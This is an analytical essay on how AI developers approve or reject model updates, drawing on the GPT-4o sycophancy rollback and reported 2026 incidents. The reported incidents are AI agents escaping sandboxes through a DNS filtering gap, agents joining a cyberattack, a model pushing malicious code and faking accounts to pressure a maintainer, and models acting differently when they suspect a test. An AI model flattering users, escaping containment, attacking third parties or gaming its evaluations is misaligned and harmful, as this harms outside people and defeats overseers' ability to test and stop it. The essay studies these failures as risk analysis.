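On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that turned out to be noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update had passed several checks. OpenAI tried it on test questions about maths, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some experienced staff who talked to it said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. The company gave more weight to the good test results than to the staff's impressions and launched the update, a decision it later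 called "the wrong call".

A longer or larger trial probably wouldn't have helped. One change in the update trained the model partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers, and OpenAI's trials use the same ratings to judge new versions. A model that had learned to please people was therefore likely to do well, and testing it with ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without correcting the error.

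The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A self-editing agent can run into the same problem when two edits that are harmless on their own cause harm in combination.

By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The fault lasted about five days and was at its worst for about three. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old version couldn't undo anything they had done on the faulty one's advice.

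Would it have been better to wait because of the testers' doubts? Suppose a good update gains 1 a week, a bad one does damage c before the rollback, and a week of further study shows which kind it is. If a share p of the updates that testers doubt are bad, waiting gives up 1 − p on average and avoids a loss of p × c. It is worthwhile when

c > (1 − p)/p.

If one doubtful update in five is bad, caution is worthwhile only when a bad update's damage exceeds four weeks of a good update's gain, but if half are bad, the threshold falls to one week's gain. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, so nobody outside the company can estimate the share of doubtful updates that are bad.

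OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception or personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. This makes approval stricter and will cause false rejections if testers' impressions are often wrong. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early and give direct feedback. Those two changes improve the evidence, so they could reduce both false approvals and false rejections.

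The missing test is hard to excuse because OpenAI had already written down the standard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped the sandbox, or sealed-off environment, where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

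OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It announced this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), which gave a second reason for slowing down. Early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold that day, while researchers used smaller runs to check how the model behaved.

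During the slowdown, OpenAI isolated its research programs more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also extended its automatic monitoring, which examines what a model does and what it writes while reasoning. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. However, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its real aims.

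On September 20, another agent escaped its restricted training environment while working on a search task. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

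Before the run, OpenAI had prepared a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the safety case assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the live internet, and monitoring detected the breach, but detection did little good while the shutdown didn't work.

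OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for other gaps. Work resumed on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In September, that would have eliminated nearly all of the two and a half hours if someone had given the order as soon as the alert came.

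### Whether the pauses were worth it

Waiting is most valuable when a loss would be hard to reverse and the developer can learn something in the meantime. Both pauses met the first condition, since stopping a training run doesn't undo an attack on another company.

The August pause met the second condition only partly. OpenAI had strengthened its defences and tested them by attacking them, but it resumed work with a false belief about what its models could reach, and discovered the mistake only when a model exploited it. A longer pause might have exposed the mistake, but only if someone had thought to test for it. Still, the August work may be one reason the September breach was discovered within 15 minutes. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

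The September pause was better designed. It dealt with a known fault, and its end depended on test results rather than a date chosen in advance. Bostrom's model also supports this kind of flexible timing.

We can't calculate whether either pause was worthwhile, because OpenAI hasn't published how much it lost. It wrote in August of "great cost and delays" and later of a competitive cost, but gave no total for either. Its most useful figure is that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. If a fixed number of computers ran only monitored work, monitoring would reduce their output by about a sixth, the equivalent of losing two months a year. The two pauses together lasted about 25 days. The real loss from monitoring is smaller, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all its computing this way and can buy more computing power. Still, a permanent safeguard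 like this could slow research more than both pauses did.

OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. This lets the company approve a limited use before it has enough evidence for a wider one. But both escapes happened during training or testing, before a model would reach either review, so only better containment could have prevented them.

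The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were undergoing tests, so the testing itself did the damage. The break-even formulas leave out this risk because they count only the time and computing power that testing takes. The attack also complicates the usual advice to test more when in doubt, because more tests of a dangerous ability give the model more opportunities to use it, unless the test environment is secure.

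Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If so, a pause at Anthropic would have taken time for little benefit. The argument depends on how well Anthropic can show that its safeguards work.

### What the approvers know

Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents evidence on misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment would probably have been noticed, and that other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway.

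The evaluation group METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

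An approval that relies on a model's limited ability is no longer justified once models become capable enough. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned, a misaligned model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards would fail half the time. The total risk is 0.05%. If the next model is just as likely to be misaligned and has the same safeguards, but has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 2.5%. A developer who assumed the new model was fine because the last one was, and both were trained the same way, would miss this fiftyfold increase.

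Anthropic still seems to have been right to approve the models. If METR's best guess is right, requiring confident proof of alignment would have meant rejecting models whose risk was low. But the reason the approval was right may not hold for a much more capable successor, and Anthropic would need better evidence to approve one.

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote but made no redactions. For two reports in November, METR had far more access, but the public saw less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

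These reports are closer to the topic of self-modification because they deal with how much AI is speeding up the research that produces the next AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Publishing all of the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

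### When the old model may be the more dangerous one

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute found no real-world harm.

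Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then tested eight models in 100 similar scenarios with a simulated internet. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected to its task.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
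| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Taken at face value, the Claude results show that rejecting a new model can be dangerous. If Anthropic had withheld every successor to Mythos 5 until it had stronger evidence, its users would have kept a model that attacked in 60% of these runs while one that attacked in 0.3% was available. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the drop. The models' written reasoning fits this. When they didn't attack, the newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 was mostly held back by practical obstacles, such as being unable to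 create an account.

The newer models may instead have behaved well because they knew they were being watched. The newer Claude models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

By a rough calculation, test awareness alone could explain Mythos 5.1's 0.3% attack rate only if the model suspected a test in almost every run. Suppose it is no safer than Mythos 5, so that it attacks in 60% of runs when it suspects nothing, but never when it suspects a test. It would then have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. If it suspected one in 90% of runs, the same overall rate would mean that it attacked in 3% of the others, a twentieth of Mythos 5's rate. This favours a real improvement, although near-universal suspicion is possible because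 a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

Another of their experiments is less favourable to the newer models. The researchers restarted the July incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still frequently continued the attack, even in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never continued, but it also showed more signs of suspecting a test. The low rates in the table may therefore be better evidence of whether a model starts an attack than of whether it abandons one already under way.

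On this evidence, replacing Mythos 5 was probably right under either reading. If the newer models are better aligned, users are safer, and if they behave well only when they suspect a test, they may be no worse than Mythos 5. But a model that recognises tests makes its own test results less informative. A developer who accepts such a model may find it harder to judge later ones, especially if it helps to build them.

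Newer models are not always safer, however. OpenAI's models attacked more often with each version. UK AISI tested the latest, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Astra's attack rate is hard to interpret because the model concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Since assuming that the old model is the safe choice would have been wrong for Mythos 5, and assuming that the new one is safer could be wrong for Astra, it makes more sense for developers to put both models through the same safety tests before deciding.

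### The missing count of good changes rejected

Companies disclose some of their mistaken approvals, often because a bad release or an attack on another company is hard to hide. There is no public count of the good changes they rejected, so we can't estimate r, the share of good changes that a company's gate blocks, or tell whether the reviews OpenAI added in 2026 have raised it.

There is also little data on mistaken approvals. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the sycophantic version was one of them and was the only one OpenAI reversed, the long-run share of updates that get reversed could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 70%. Counting reversals also misses updates that were slightly worse than the old version but not bad enough to undo.

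Companies release too few whole models for such figures to become precise soon, but agents make many more edits to their own prompts and tools. By retesting a random sample of 100 rejected edits, with enough new tasks for each, a company could estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share of its rejected edits that were good. Publishing that share would reveal very little to competitors about how its models work.
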